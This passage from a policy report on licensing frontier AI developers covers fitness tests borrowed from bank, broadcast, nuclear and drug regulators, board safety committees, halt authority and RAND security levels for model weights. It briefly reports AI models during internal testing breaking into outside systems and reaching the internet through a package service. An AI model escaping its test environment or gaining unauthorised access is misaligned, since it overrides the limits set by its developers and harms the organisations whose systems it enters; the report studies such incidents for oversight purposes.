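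In a joint venture, it may be unclear whether either partner controls the venture. Suppose two companies, each with $2 billion of revenue, own equal halves of a venture that trains a frontier model and sells nothing. Under SB 53, each could argue that it doesn't control the venture because it can't act without the other. If a court agreed, the partners' revenue would not count and the venture would not be a large developer. Under the 25 percent test in bank law, both partners would control the venture.

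A law may apply to a developer with a foreign parent without giving examiners access to the parent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It can therefore apply to a foreign developer, but New York officials can't simply inspect a laboratory in Paris or Beijing. The Fed requires the largest foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under one American holding company. An AI regulator could similarly require a foreign developer to set up a local company with its own staff and legal responsibility for the model. The regulator's examiners would then see how that company deployed the model, but perhaps very little of how the parent had trained it.

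Applying the banking rule adopted after BCCI would go further, admitting a foreign developer only if its home country supervised the whole group. Today that would exclude nearly all foreign developers, because governments have not set up such supervision for AI. A foreign developer that publishes its model's weights can reach American users without an American subsidiary, though regulators could restrict the American companies that host the model.

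## What would make a developer or its leaders unfit to hold a license?

Once a law has settled which company needs a license and who controls that company, officials have to decide whether to trust them with one. Bank supervisors use a fit-and-proper test to assess whether the people who own or run a firm are honest, competent and independent enough to do so. American regulators of broadcasting, nuclear power and medicines have also judged the past conduct of whole companies. Officials licensing AI developers would probably need to judge both the people and the company.

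### How the European Central Bank assesses a director

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the 112 largest or most important banks in the euro area and the countries that have joined its system. It assesses everyone who joins their boards, including non-executive directors, who made up two-thirds of its cases in 2025. The appointing bank files a questionnaire, a CV, the candidate's criminal record and details of any investigations, dismissals, insolvencies or refused licenses. Candidates sign a declaration that they know they can lose the approval if their answers are false or incomplete (ECB, 2021).

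The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets out the criteria. A chief executive should have ten years of recent experience in banking or finance, much of it in senior posts. An executive director needs five years and a non-executive director three. Someone who falls short can still pass if the bank justifies the choice, for example by providing a training plan or showing that the board lacks an information technology specialist.

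The ECB presumes that a candidate has a good reputation unless there are objective grounds for doubt. Criminal cases count most, and even a pending prosecution is relevant. A single minor sanction from a financial regulator normally doesn't disqualify a candidate, but a large fine or direct involvement in a serious management failure can. A finding that did not lead to a prison sentence usually stops counting after five years. Hiding a case from the supervisor counts against a candidate in its own right.

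Supervisors then look for conflicts of interest. They presume a conflict if the candidate owns more than 1 percent of the bank, owes it more than €200,000, not counting an ordinary private mortgage, or has done business with it in the past two years. A conflict disqualifies the candidate only if it is serious and the bank can't manage it. The candidate must also have enough time for the job and add something the board needs.

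The ECB can hold directors responsible for failures outside their own department. If a candidate for chair, chief executive or another executive post at a larger bank once sat on the board of a financial firm where a failure occurred, the ECB asks what the candidate knew and whether they challenged their colleagues. It does this only if the failure was recent and severe, and a court or regulator (which can be the ECB itself) has already established it.

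New chief executives and chairs of a group's main bank normally have to attend an interview, and a second one follows if doubts remain. The ECB can approve, approve with conditions or refuse. Before refusing, it gives the bank and the candidate at least two weeks to respond, usually in writing. Decisions took 113 days on average in 2025.

Approved directors must remain suitable, and their banks must report any new fact that might change the assessment. According to ECB (2022), banks reported few of these facts in 2021, and most came from other sources. A final court decision should start a reassessment, but a newspaper story or a whistleblower's complaint can't do so by itself. In severe cases the ECB can remove a director who has not broken any rule.

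### British responsibility and American removal

Britain tries harder to connect each failure to a named person. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can punish a manager who was responsible for that area and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The firm itself checks more junior staff who could do significant harm in their jobs, and certifies them every year.

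The government now wants to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) would remove annual certification from the statute, after several firms complained that the certificate had become a formality. It would also let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval, and cut the deadline for deciding the rest from three months to two. These changes need an act of Parliament. Meanwhile, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, has relaxed some of its own rules, with most of the changes taking effect from April 24, according to its *PS26/6* (2026).

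British regulators must issue formal warning and decision notices when they approve a manager subject to conditions. The notices are meant as a safeguard, since the manager may challenge them before a tribunal, but they carry such a stigma that regulators seldom impose conditions. The Treasury plans to let firms request conditional approval themselves, which would avoid the notices.

Two cases against Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, suggest that British regulators consider misleading them more serious than trying to unmask an anonymous critic. In 2016 Staley tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticizing a colleague, and in 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for this but let him keep his job. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts in finance for approving a letter that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.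 A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

An established, healthy American bank can generally appoint a director without a regulator's approval. The law relies more on removal, for which the regulator must prove three things. The banker must have done something wrong, such as breaking the law or engaging in an unsafe practice. The conduct must have harmed the bank or its depositors, been likely to harm them, or enriched the banker. The banker must also have been dishonest or shown a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A banker who contests the charges gets a hearing and can appeal to a federal court. A banker who loses is barred from the whole industry unless regulators later consent to a return.

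Many cases end in a settlement. John Stumpf, who ran Wells Fargo while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty in 2020, more than three years after leaving the bank. The American test gives individuals more protection than the European one. Applied to AI, it would also let an honest but incompetent chief executive stay in the job, unless their carelessness was persistent enough to count as disregard.

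### Do the tests keep anyone out, or change how they behave?

Very few candidates are formally rejected. In 2025 the ECB received 1,672 new cases. It found some concern in about 41 percent of its assessments, most often about time, experience or conflicts of interest, and attached conditions or similar terms to 9 percent of its decisions. Banks withdrew 30 candidates after learning that a refusal was likely. Investors gave 110 notices of large or increased stakes, and three notices were withdrawn after a negative assessment, as was one of the year's license applications.

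British regulators approved 92 percent of senior manager applications in 2024/25 but only 62 percent of applications from new firms, according to the FCA's *Theme 1*. Most of the other applicants withdrew. These figures understate the effect of the tests, because a bank that doubts a candidate will pass can choose someone else before it applies.

Some evidence suggests that supervisors can recognize a bad appointment. In *The importance of the SSM’s fitness and propriety work for banks’ performance*, Faella, Scheins and colleagues (2025) studied European banks from 2014 to 2023. Banks performed worse after appointing people about whom supervisors had raised concerns, and the effect was due to cases where the concerns were severe. However, struggling banks may find it harder to recruit good directors, so the appointments may not have caused all of the decline.

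It is less certain whether the tests change behavior. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the British industry. Some described more conscientious decisions and better records, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. The banks' trade association surveyed 60 senior managers and found more caution at the top but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. In Australia, *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organizations and found that executives who felt more accountable managed risk more diligently. All three studies rely on what managers say about themselves, and none shows how similar firms behaved without the rules.

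Hickman and Brener's interviewees also mentioned two problems that AI regulators would probably face. British firms must give references for senior staff who move, to stop bad managers from starting again elsewhere, but firms fear lawsuits, so they keep the references vague. Candidates from less regulated industries often wait a long time for approval, and nearly every AI executive would come from such an industry.

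### When a company's past cost it a license

RKO General, an American broadcaster owned by a tire manufacturer, is the best-known company to have lost a license over its character. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to renew its television licenses in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. The FCC cited pressure on the parent's suppliers to buy advertising, the parent's improper payments, false financial reports, and RKO's lack of candor with the FCC. In 1981 a federal appeals court upheld only the loss of the Boston license, and only for lack of candor, because RKO had not told the FCC the facts about a securities investigation into its parent. RKO left the air in Boston the next year.

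The cases over RKO's other licenses took much longer. The first challenge to its licenses dated from 1965. In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to keep the 14 it still held, partly because it had defrauded advertisers. The FCC encouraged settlements, and RKO sold its stations over the next few years.

In 1986 the FCC narrowed the kinds of misconduct it would consider when judging whether a broadcaster was fit to hold a license. It focused on lies to the FCC, violations of broadcasting law, and a short list of other misconduct that a court or agency had already established, generally within the past ten years. In 1990 it added all felony convictions. A broadcaster can defend itself by showing that senior managers were not involved, that it dealt with those responsible, or that it has behaved well since.

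Nuclear regulators have been more willing to accept a reformed company. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut while it examined the owner's competence and integrity. Operators had cheated on licensing exams, and in 1984 the company pleaded guilty to a charge over falsified leak tests. The NRC let the reactor restart in 1985 under a reorganized company, with restrictions on the roles of people connected with the misconduct.

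Construction workers at the South Texas nuclear plant intimidated the inspectors who checked their work. In 1980 the NRC warned the plant's owner that leaving its responsibilities to a contractor, or failing to keep itself informed, could by itself justify refusing a license. The owner replaced the contractor, and in 1984 a licensing board found that the owner had the necessary character.

The FDA developed two remedies after a scandal in the late 1980s, when generic drug companies bribed its staff and some submitted fraudulent test results. One of them, its integrity policy, lets the FDA stop reviewing a company's applications until it knows which data are reliable. The company must identify everyone involved in the wrongdoing, remove them from work on its applications, and usually hire outside experts to audit its data. In 2009 the FDA applied the policy to one factory of the Indian company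 Ranbaxy, and Ranbaxy's applications that did not depend on that factory could proceed.

Under a 1992 law, the FDA must bar a company convicted of a felony over a generic drug application from submitting more such applications for one to ten years. It must also bar people convicted of felonies over drug approval from the industry for life, except those who give investigators substantial help.

| Rules | What counts most | How old or related | How to recover |
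|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, for directors | Crimes, financial sanctions, concealment from supervisors | Usually five years | Time, good conduct and openness about the past |
| FCC, since 1986 | Lies to the FCC, breaches of its rules, felonies | Usually ten years | A clean later record and action against those responsible |
| NRC | Falsified records, cheating, loss of control over contractors | No fixed limit, but must bear on safe operation | New managers, and limits on the people involved |
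| FDA integrity policy | Fraudulent data and bribery | Must affect the reliability of applications | An outside audit and a plan of correction |
| FDA debarment of companies | Felonies over generic drug applications | Only those felonies | Waiting one to ten years, or an earlier return after proven reform |

Deceiving the regulator rightly counts heavily against a firm almost everywhere. Officials can supervise a firm that makes mistakes, but their inspections are of little use if they can't trust its answers.

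### A hypothetical application

Suppose a developer called Tarn, valued at $60 billion, applies for a firm license. Its founder and chief executive has nine years of experience in AI. She disclosed in the application that her previous company paid $3 million six years ago to settle claims that it had misled customers. Last year Tarn released a model two weeks before finishing safety tests that it had publicly promised to complete before release.

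A regulator copying the ECB would not refuse her over the settlement, which is old, modest and disclosed. Her nine years fall just short of the ECB's ten-year threshold, but applying it strictly would make no sense in an industry where several leading companies are younger than that. The early release is more difficult because it is recent and directly related to the license. Examiners would ask who decided on it, what the unfinished tests later showed, and whether anyone told the public. If she answered frankly, they might approve her on condition that Tarn send them its completed test results before each of its next few releases.

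Tarn's head of safety used to run security at another developer, which suffered a serious theft and concealed it. His emails show that he wanted to report it and that his superiors overruled him. The ECB considers what a director knew and did, so its approach would help him. His $30 million of Tarn shares are a greater worry. They amount to 0.05 percent of the company, far below the ECB's 1 percent threshold, but they are most of his wealth, and delaying a launch could reduce their value. An AI regulator should therefore compare a stake with the person's wealth as well as with the size of the company. It could also require that he report directly to the board and that his bonus not depend on release dates.

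It would make sense to vet a developer's head of safety even if that person does not sit on the board. European rules for banks are moving this way. The heads of control functions, such as risk management, will face mandatory assessments at large banks, according to the *Consultation paper on the review of the Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines*, published by Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV.

The third person is an investor with 45 percent of Tarn's votes. Last year he told a securities regulator that he had bought his shares with his own money, but a foreign government's fund had lent him most of the money. Because the lie is recent and concerns who controls the company, officials should refuse to approve him, and Tarn could not have its license while he kept his votes. He could sell most of his shares or hand his votes to an independent trustee, and perhaps reapply after some years. Tarn's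 staff could then keep working on its models under approved control, which is much better than closing the company because of one owner.

### Broken promises, hidden incidents and retaliation

A licensing authority would have to weigh the records of existing developers. Many of these developers' safety commitments were voluntary, so breaking them was usually not illegal.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team never received it. OpenAI had dissolved the team by then, and one of the team's leaders had resigned in protest. Altman replied to the criticism by agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do."

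Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and first published safety information about it roughly three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment to transparency. Google, which had called the March version experimental, said it was meeting its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It announced the change and argued that stopping on its own would not help if competitors continued.

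These cases should not count equally. Anthropic gave up the most important promise of the three, but the public could see it happen and judge the reasons. OpenAI's staff and the public had reason to believe the computing power was coming. A regulator should care most about whether a company misled people about what it was doing. If officials punished every abandoned promise as severely as a broken law, developers would promise less, and the cautious companies that had promised most would have the worst records. Once a commitment becomes a condition of a license, breaking it should count fully against the company.

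Concealed incidents deserve more weight because a supervisor depends on hearing about them. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They did not consider the breach a national security threat, because the hacker had taken no customer data and appeared to have no link to a foreign government. OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to report it. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report today either, since it covers unauthorized access to a model's weights only when someone dies or is injured as a result. A licensing law would need to impose a broader reporting duty before a supervisor could fairly treat such silence as misconduct. OpenAI's public account of its September 2026 incident should count in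 its favor, much as the ECB credits good conduct since an offense.

Retaliation against staff also matters, because they are often the first to know about a problem. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, but journalists then found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

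The evidence in individual disputes is often weaker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 for leaking information, said his memo to the board about poor security had contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI denied this. A licensing authority should not decide fitness on one side's account, but it could obtain the memo and the personnel file and interview the people involved. Under NRC rules, a licensee that retaliates against workers for raising safety concerns can be fined or lose its license. If a company has a written policy like OpenAI's, ordering it to withdraw the policy and tell all current and former staff seems proportionate. A chief executive who lied to examiners about such a policy should lose approval.

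### Could officials use a fitness test to punish a company?

The more a fitness decision depends on judgment, the more easily a politician can use it to punish an opponent. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, Richard Nixon was recorded saying that the newspaper would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both licenses but had to spend heavily to defend them.

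The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 make the danger much less hypothetical. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The government argued that the military could not rely on a supplier that might restrict its technology during an operation.

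Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came during this dispute. A White House spokesman said the administration was working with the industry to balance innovation with national security, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

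If a license had required "good character" or service to "the national interest," officials could have treated Anthropic's refusal as proof that it was unfit. Anthropic would then have risked its whole business, whereas the February measures mainly threatened its work for the government and military contractors. A statute that listed the grounds for denying a license would have made this much harder, because declining a contract would not be among them.

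A list can't prevent selective enforcement, though. Every leading developer has broken a promise or had a security lapse, so hostile officials could investigate one company's record and ignore another's. An independent commission would help, but President Trump has dismissed members of several commissions that Congress designed to be independent.

The disputes also weaken the argument that refusing to create a license keeps companies safe from political pressure. The administration acted against Anthropic under procurement and export laws, without any licensing statute. A license that officials could deny or revoke only on narrow grounds, with a quick appeal, could leave developers better protected than they are now, but only if Congress also limited the use of those other laws to apply political pressure. Without those limits, licensing would give officials another way to pressure developers.

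Licenses can also end up protecting the companies that hold them. *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), by a former FCC chairman, describes how broadcasters gradually weakened the public duties attached to their licenses while keeping the privileges. Vague standards may therefore lead regulators to be lenient with well-connected companies as easily as to persecute unpopular ones.

### What a fair fitness decision would require

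The statute should name the conduct that counts toward unfitness, such as lying to examiners, hiding a reportable incident, retaliating against staff, or repeatedly breaking license conditions. It should limit how far back officials can look, except for deception the company kept hidden. It should also say that a developer's political views, public criticism of the government, and choice of lawful customers are irrelevant.

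Existing administrative law requires an agency to give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before revoking most federal licenses, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action. An AI law could add a hearing before someone who had not led the investigation, written reasons with the secrets removed, and a prompt appeal. The license should normally stay in force during the appeal, but officials could restrict a particular activity if the danger is urgent.

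The Constitution sets further limits. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's rule that gave the mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks, because publishers might censor themselves to stay in the mayor's favor. In 2024 it ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could sue the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office. The NRA alleged that the official had pressured insurers to drop the group over its views.

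How far the free-speech cases protect a developer depends on what the license restricts. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably covers algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but not the model's weights. They expect courts to accept a system for approving models if its procedures are sound and Congress has authorized it in a new statute. They see little risk from due process claims, though they advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Due process would probably matter more for a fitness test, since a refusal can end a named person's career.

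If the European experience is any guide, most applicants who fail would never use these protections. They would withdraw after a private warning, leaving no decision to appeal and no record of the officials' objections. A licensing law could require the regulator to put its objections in writing before an applicant withdraws, and to report every year how many applicants withdrew and on what grounds.

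## What safety governance and security could a license require?

Even honest, competent managers can release a dangerous model if nobody in the company has the authority to stop them. They can also lose control of the model's weights if too many people can copy them. A license could therefore set conditions on how a developer organizes its safety work and protects its secrets. Some AI companies have already accepted such conditions, either voluntarily or because a state official insisted.

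### A board safety committee

Directors learn about an AI company mostly from its chief executive, who usually wants to ship the next release. A safety committee helps directors hear of dangers in time and judge them without weighing them against revenue. OpenAI's committee is the most useful example, because two state attorneys general made its powers a condition of the company's 2025 restructuring.

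OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so both states could object to its recapitalization under charity law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Delaware obtained for not objecting. When the company's directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

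The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds terms that resemble supervision. A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

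Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, called the rule about the mission "a critical foundational requirement." But the attorneys general could demand these terms only because OpenAI began as a charity, so they couldn't demand the same of SpaceX. They also can't order the committee to use its powers. And the terms allow all but two of the nonprofit's directors to sit on the company's board, so most of them could be overseeing a board they belong to.

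Anthropic relies on people outside the company to choose directors. When it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it planned for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic to select a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. The trustees influence safety only through the directors they pick; they don't review models. The plan also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A regulator that wanted to rely on the trust would have to make the trust's powers a condition of the license, so that stockholders could not weaken them without official permission.

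### A named executive and an independent risk function

Naming an accountable executive guards against finding, after an accident, that several committees discussed a decision but nobody made it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that developers record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The decision-maker's name would be public, but only a supervisor would receive the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object safely.

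Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, divides responsibility for risk four ways. Managers answer for the risks their work creates, an executive monitors those risks, auditors check that the arrangements work, and the board oversees everyone. The monitoring executive may not also run the business that creates the risks.

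OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public response to the code and to California's SB 53. Its very short section on responsibility makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the code, under the oversight of the Irish company's directors. It doesn't name an executive. Under a license, officials could reject this arrangement and ask OpenAI to name a responsible person.

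A separate risk function guards against a conflict of interest. If the head of safety works for the head of products, objecting to a launch means opposing their own boss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from leaders across the company, recommend safeguards. Top management can reject the group's recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. Large American banks must have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A similar rule for AI developers would ensure that directors heard about a rejected recommendation from the person who made it.

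### Internal audit and protected reporting

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls exist and work as described. They are most valuable when each team assumes another has checked. Engineers saw unauthorized network traffic during OpenAI's internal testing in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. By then the company's models had broken into outside systems. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four incidents in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems.

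Both companies found evidence that they had held for some time. A license could require firms to search for such evidence routinely, using people who did not build the controls and who can report directly to the board.

Employees may notice a problem before any auditor does, and a protected reporting channel makes it harder for a manager to bury their warning. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting those risks. The largest developers must also accept anonymous reports internally and pass them to officers and directors at least every quarter. But contractors, and engineers whose jobs don't involve safety, may not have the same protection. A license could let anyone working for the developer report problems directly to an examiner.

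OpenAI now lets any employee propose that the company publish an account of an incident, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This policy is more open than the company's silence about the 2023 theft from its messaging system, though OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision.

### Authority to stop a model

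Halt authority is meant to prevent a dangerous run from continuing while people look for someone senior enough to end it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company is trying to eliminate it. The central system acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If the central system fails, the models stop too.

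The technology would have saved only part of the time OpenAI lost on September 20, because the run continued for more than two hours after reviewers began looking at the alert. A license should therefore also specify who can order a halt. Toyota let any worker on its assembly line stop production without being punished, and Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this as a precedent. An AI developer could let the engineer on duty stop a run and require a senior manager's approval to restart it.

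Mistaken halts would cost money. If a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, every idle hour wastes $300,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but an engineer who expected to answer for the loss might hesitate to halt the run. Examiners could check for such hesitation by ordering an unannounced drill and timing the whole process, including the decision.

Authority over releases should begin with internal use, before the public release. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI requires a safety review before staff can use a model this way. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote to satisfy the law, covers internal use only "in some cases." A license could require the review that OpenAI now does voluntarily.

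### RAND's security levels

Securing a model's weights guards against a thief getting the finished model without its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, introduced the security scale that most discussions use. The scale defines each level by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Approximate resources behind the attack |
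|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

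The definitions would suit a license because they describe a result. OpenAI's framework instead lists the company's measures, which include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve access and holding standard security certificates. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show which attackers OpenAI expects to defeat.

Public evidence on how secure developers are is poor. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at level 2 or 3. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety practices, found that their published policies planned for only level 3 or 4 even for powerful AI. When Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, which would put it at around level 3 at the time. This evidence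 is too rough and too old for a licensing decision, so a regulator would first need to test each developer itself.

The forum post suggests that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research and very large investments. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't get developers to Level 5. One likely reason is that a developer would pay the full cost of the protection, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

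A license that demanded level 5 immediately would probably shut down every frontier developer. A more practical license would require level 3 at the start and set dates for the higher levels, perhaps with help from intelligence agencies. It should also cover intrusions by a developer's own models, which RAND's scale was not built for because it ranks human attackers. In July, one of OpenAI's own models reached the internet through an internal service for storing software packages.

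### Algorithmic secrets and staff vetting

Training methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and researchers' memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the RAND scale to these secrets and identify 44 ways to steal them. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could easily exploit people, for example through a careless conversation or a conference talk.

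The main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the information their work requires. At level 3, a developer would classify its information, divide its networks and run a program to detect disloyal insiders. Levels 4 and 5 could involve shielded rooms, government-standard background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

Those measures could make the company less safe in other ways. A researcher who can't see a colleague's work won't notice its flaws, and a safety team without access to a secret project can't object to it. Any license that required compartments should give safety staff, auditors and examiners access to all of them.

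Vetting guards against bribed employees and people a foreign government has placed in the company. OpenAI says it screens employees and contractors, but its framework doesn't explain how. Government-standard checks on everyone would be slow and could exclude many of the foreign researchers American developers depend on. Matching the check to each person's access would make more sense, with the strictest checks reserved for the few people who can copy weights or switch off the monitoring.

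### Do formal powers change conduct?

The best-known evidence that a strong risk function helps comes from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was a senior executive, and if their pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The score also depended on how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

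Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher returns and lower tail risk during it. The study measures tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher profits the next year.

However, the banks mostly chose these arrangements for themselves. Cautious directors may have both appointed powerful risk officers and avoided risky mortgages, so forcing a reckless bank to appoint one might achieve little. The study also measures harm to shareholders, who would bear only a small part of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

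Evidence on compulsory structures is more mixed. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made large banks separate their risk committees from their audit committees, their financial reporting improved compared with that of banks the rule didn't affect. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the banks took less risk. *Risk governance* found better performance at American banks whose boards began setting explicit limits on risk after regulators intervened. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, raises the possibility that banks obey such rules while treating the new committee and officer as a nuisance.

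OpenAI's board had much more formal power than any bank's risk officer. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this, and no investor could outvote them. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of those employees also expected to profit from a planned share sale. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

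The episode led OpenAI to begin the restructuring that the attorneys general later reviewed, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen considers the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the company. The events of 2023 support the slightly different criticism that the nonprofit tried to impose its values and failed.

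The directors told the staff very little about their reasons, and a board with better evidence and more support might have won. A license might have helped by giving the directors a supervisor to consult, who could have interviewed the staff privately before anyone was dismissed. The supervisor could also have told Microsoft that a team moving there would face the same questions.

The banking study and the OpenAI case are compatible because they involve different kinds of power. A bank's risk officer turns down trades and loans every week, and few of those decisions threaten the chief executive's job. OpenAI's directors suddenly fired a chief executive whom nearly everyone in the company wanted to keep. A license should probably put more weight on powers that people use routinely, such as signing off on a release or stopping a run, than on the power to dismiss a chief executive. Even routine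 powers depend partly on informal norms about who may contradict whom.

### Prescribing structures or results

Regulators could write many of these conditions to require either a particular structure, such as having a chief risk officer, or a result. For example, they could require that staff can stop any model within a minute, or that attackers at RAND's level 4 can't obtain the weights, and let the company work out how to achieve it.

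There is a good case for leaving the design to the developers. They know their own systems best, and those systems change quickly. OpenAI rebuilt its research network after the July break-in, and a detailed rule written in June might have obliged it to keep the design that had failed. The companies also differ too much for one organization chart to suit them all. A committee in a nonprofit parent makes sense at OpenAI but not at Google. A company could also easily satisfy a structural rule on paper, for example by setting up the safety team that the White House Accord calls for but giving it no power.

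Officials can't wait for serious failures to show whether a developer's safeguards work, because such failures are rare and may be irreversible. A developer that has never reported a theft may have excellent security, or it may have been lucky or failed to notice a theft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of attacker that a nuclear power plant must be able to repel. Each plant designs its own defense, and a mock attack force tries to defeat it at least every three years. AI examiners could similarly hire a team to try to steal a developer's model weights.

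A drill cannot show whether a head of safety would oppose the chief executive over a launch worth billions of dollars, so the law would have to prescribe some structure, including who appoints the head of safety, who can dismiss them, and which decisions need their signature. The developer could design the rest and change it as it learned, as long as the regulator had to approve any change that weakened those protections. At present, OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and material changes go to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors but do not need a public official's approval.

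## Can a regulator judge a company's safety culture?

A safety officer with the power to stop a release may never use it if colleagues treat every objection as disloyalty. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. Nuclear regulators have tried to assess it for decades, and their experience suggests that officials can recognize some signs of a bad culture but can't measure culture precisely enough to revoke a license on that basis alone.

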